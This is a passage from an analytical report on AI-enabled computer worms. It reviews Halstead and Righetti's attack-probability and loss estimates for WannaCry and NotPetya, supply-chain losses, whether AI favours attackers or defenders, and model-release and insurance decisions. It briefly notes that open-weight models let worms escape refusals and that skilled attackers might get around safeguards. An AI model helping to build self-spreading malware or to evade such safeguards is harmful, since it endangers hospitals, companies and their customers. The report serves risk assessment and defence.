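The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of these experts had commented on drafts of the report. The respondents had no chance to discuss their answers with one another. Nobody can score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result.

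The model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which fits lone hackers badly. An 85% chance that at least one lone professional is willing corresponds to about two willing people on average. If each independently has a 2% chance of being able to build the worm (25% × 8%), the chance of an attack rises from 1.7% to 3.7%. Halstead and Righetti say that in hindsight a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

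### Why the number of infected machines is a poor measure of harm

The damage in these calculations is at least as uncertain as the chance of an attack. The two best-studied worms had very different costs per machine, so multiplying an epidemic model's count of infected machines by a fixed cost would not reliably estimate losses.

| Worm | Machines infected | Estimated loss | Loss per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
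| WannaCry | 230,000 | About $1 billion | $4,300 |
| NotPetya | 670,000 | About $10 billion | $15,000 |

NotPetya made whole computers unusable, whereas WannaCry mainly encrypted data files. Conficker infected about 10 million machines, roughly 15 times as many as NotPetya, without destroying their data.

The number of NotPetya infections is doubtful. Halstead and Righetti derive it from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. Microsoft's early figure was fewer than 20,000 machines, which would put the loss per machine at over $500,000. Multiplying that loss by the number of machines in a future outbreak would give a total over 30 times as high as using the figure in the table.

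The estimate for WannaCry is weaker still. Halstead and Righetti extrapolated it from the cost to the English health service, which was £6 million for hospitals in one study and £92 million in a government estimate. They consider a global loss of $1 billion to $4 billion credible. The $4 billion figure assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, so it isn't independent evidence.

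Much of the harm also falls on companies with no infected machines. Halstead and Righetti rely on a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who identified eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit directly. Those companies' reported losses totaled $1.8 billion. The researchers compared the companies' customers with similar companies that had other suppliers, and found that the customers lost $7.3 billion in revenue, four times as much as the direct victims. If a factory closed because its shipping company couldn't deliver parts, an SIR model would count it as a healthy, susceptible site.

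The $9.1 billion total could be too high, because some of the lost sales may have gone to competitors or taken place later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where most of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti made a second estimate, of only $2.6 billion worldwide, from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm had cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. They trust this estimate less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

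The damage also depends on how the infections are distributed among organizations. Imagine 100 companies with 1,000 computers each and a worm that infects 10,000 computers. If it infects every computer in ten companies, those ten have to close. If it instead infects a tenth of the computers in every company, and that is enough to stop work, all 100 have to close.

Extrapolating both infections and costs can produce absurd results. WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before somebody activated its kill switch. Halstead and Righetti calculated that 13 more hours at that rate would have meant 444 million infections and $3.9 trillion in damage, although only about 400 million machines were vulnerable. They reject the result because the spread would have slowed, defenders would have responded, and the damage would probably not have grown in proportion to infections. They estimate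 that a worst case in 2017 would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, and say that better security may have lowered the figure since.

The insurance market Lloyd's reached a similar total in 2019 using a different method. It estimated how many companies in each industry a worm would infect, how long they would be out of action, and how much their suppliers and customers would lose. Losses in its three scenarios range from $85 billion to $193 billion. In the mildest, indirect losses are less than half of direct losses, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found them to be four times as large as direct losses. This may partly be because the Lloyd's worm infects 250,000 companies, so many of the customers are direct victims themselves.

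### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In calculating the added risk, Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that AI gives defenders no benefit. They call the real balance between attackers and defenders uncertain and likely to change over time. If AI also helps defenders, the added risk could be much smaller than they calculate.

Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms favour attackers economically. Their worm is meant to run on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and an AI company can't stop it by refusing requests. The point about refusals is strong for any worm that uses an open-weight model. The point about cost is less novel than it sounds, because Slammer also spread using its victims' resources. An AI worm adds free problem-solving on each machine, for which an attacker would otherwise have to pay a skilled person or an AI company.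 The attacker still has to pay to develop the worm.

The decline of worms after 2005 is the best evidence that defenders can win. Microsoft introduced regular patches in 2003 in response to major worms. The next year it changed the update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current software from 5% to 90%. Better e-mail filters blocked another route for worms. The EternalBlue exploit could take over a machine by itself, but today an attacker would probably need to chain three or four exploits to do the same. AI could continue this trend by finding flaws before a product is released.

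An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, but a patch protects only the machines it has been installed on. Suppose a patch reveals a flaw and most owners take 60 days to install it. An attacker who needs 90 days to write an exploit is too late, but one who needs five days with AI has 55 days to use it. Automatic updates would shorten those 60 days, but AI that helps the software company write the patch sooner would not.

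Attackers could therefore gain first from a sudden improvement in AI, especially against machines that owners rarely update, such as hospital equipment and home routers. Defenders may gain more later if software companies use the same models to remove flaws from new products. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects AI agents to eventually dominate both attack and defense, but it's still unclear from that forecast which side will benefit more.

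### Which model for which decision?

A security team needs an epidemic model to estimate how quickly it must isolate infected machines, because the answer depends on how soon each machine infects another. To decide which machines to patch first, the team needs a map of its network and has to consider what each machine does. A payroll server that can reach every office may be worth patching before 500 laptops that can reach only a printer.

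An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to know who would gain a new ability from it. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about two alternatives to publishing the model's weights without safeguards: keeping the weights private and blocking dangerous requests, or giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough, and several thought skilled attackers could get around the safeguards.

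A risk estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion, while OpenAI's safety framework tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. A worm like NotPetya would far exceed SB 53's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

Insurers also need to know how many of their customers could suffer losses at the same time, including those who depend on the same supplier. In the example above, the expected loss is $420 million a year, but the actual loss is zero in most years and $10 billion in the year of an attack. An insurer that set aside only the expected loss each year would need 24 years to save enough for one attack.

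| Decision | Suitable model | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to respond | Epidemic model with removal and a limited number of targets | Time from one infection to the next; number of vulnerable machines within reach; time needed to detect and isolate a machine |
| What to patch first | Network model with differences between machines | Which machines can reach which; where patches are missing; days from a patch to a working exploit; cost of losing each machine |
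| Whether and how to release an AI model | Model of attackers' capability and willingness | How much the model helps people of known skill to develop exploits and to build the rest of a worm, with and without safeguards; how quickly defenders benefit |
| How to price and limit insurance | Loss scenarios that include supply chains | Software and suppliers that customers share; length of shutdowns; losses at companies with no infected machines |
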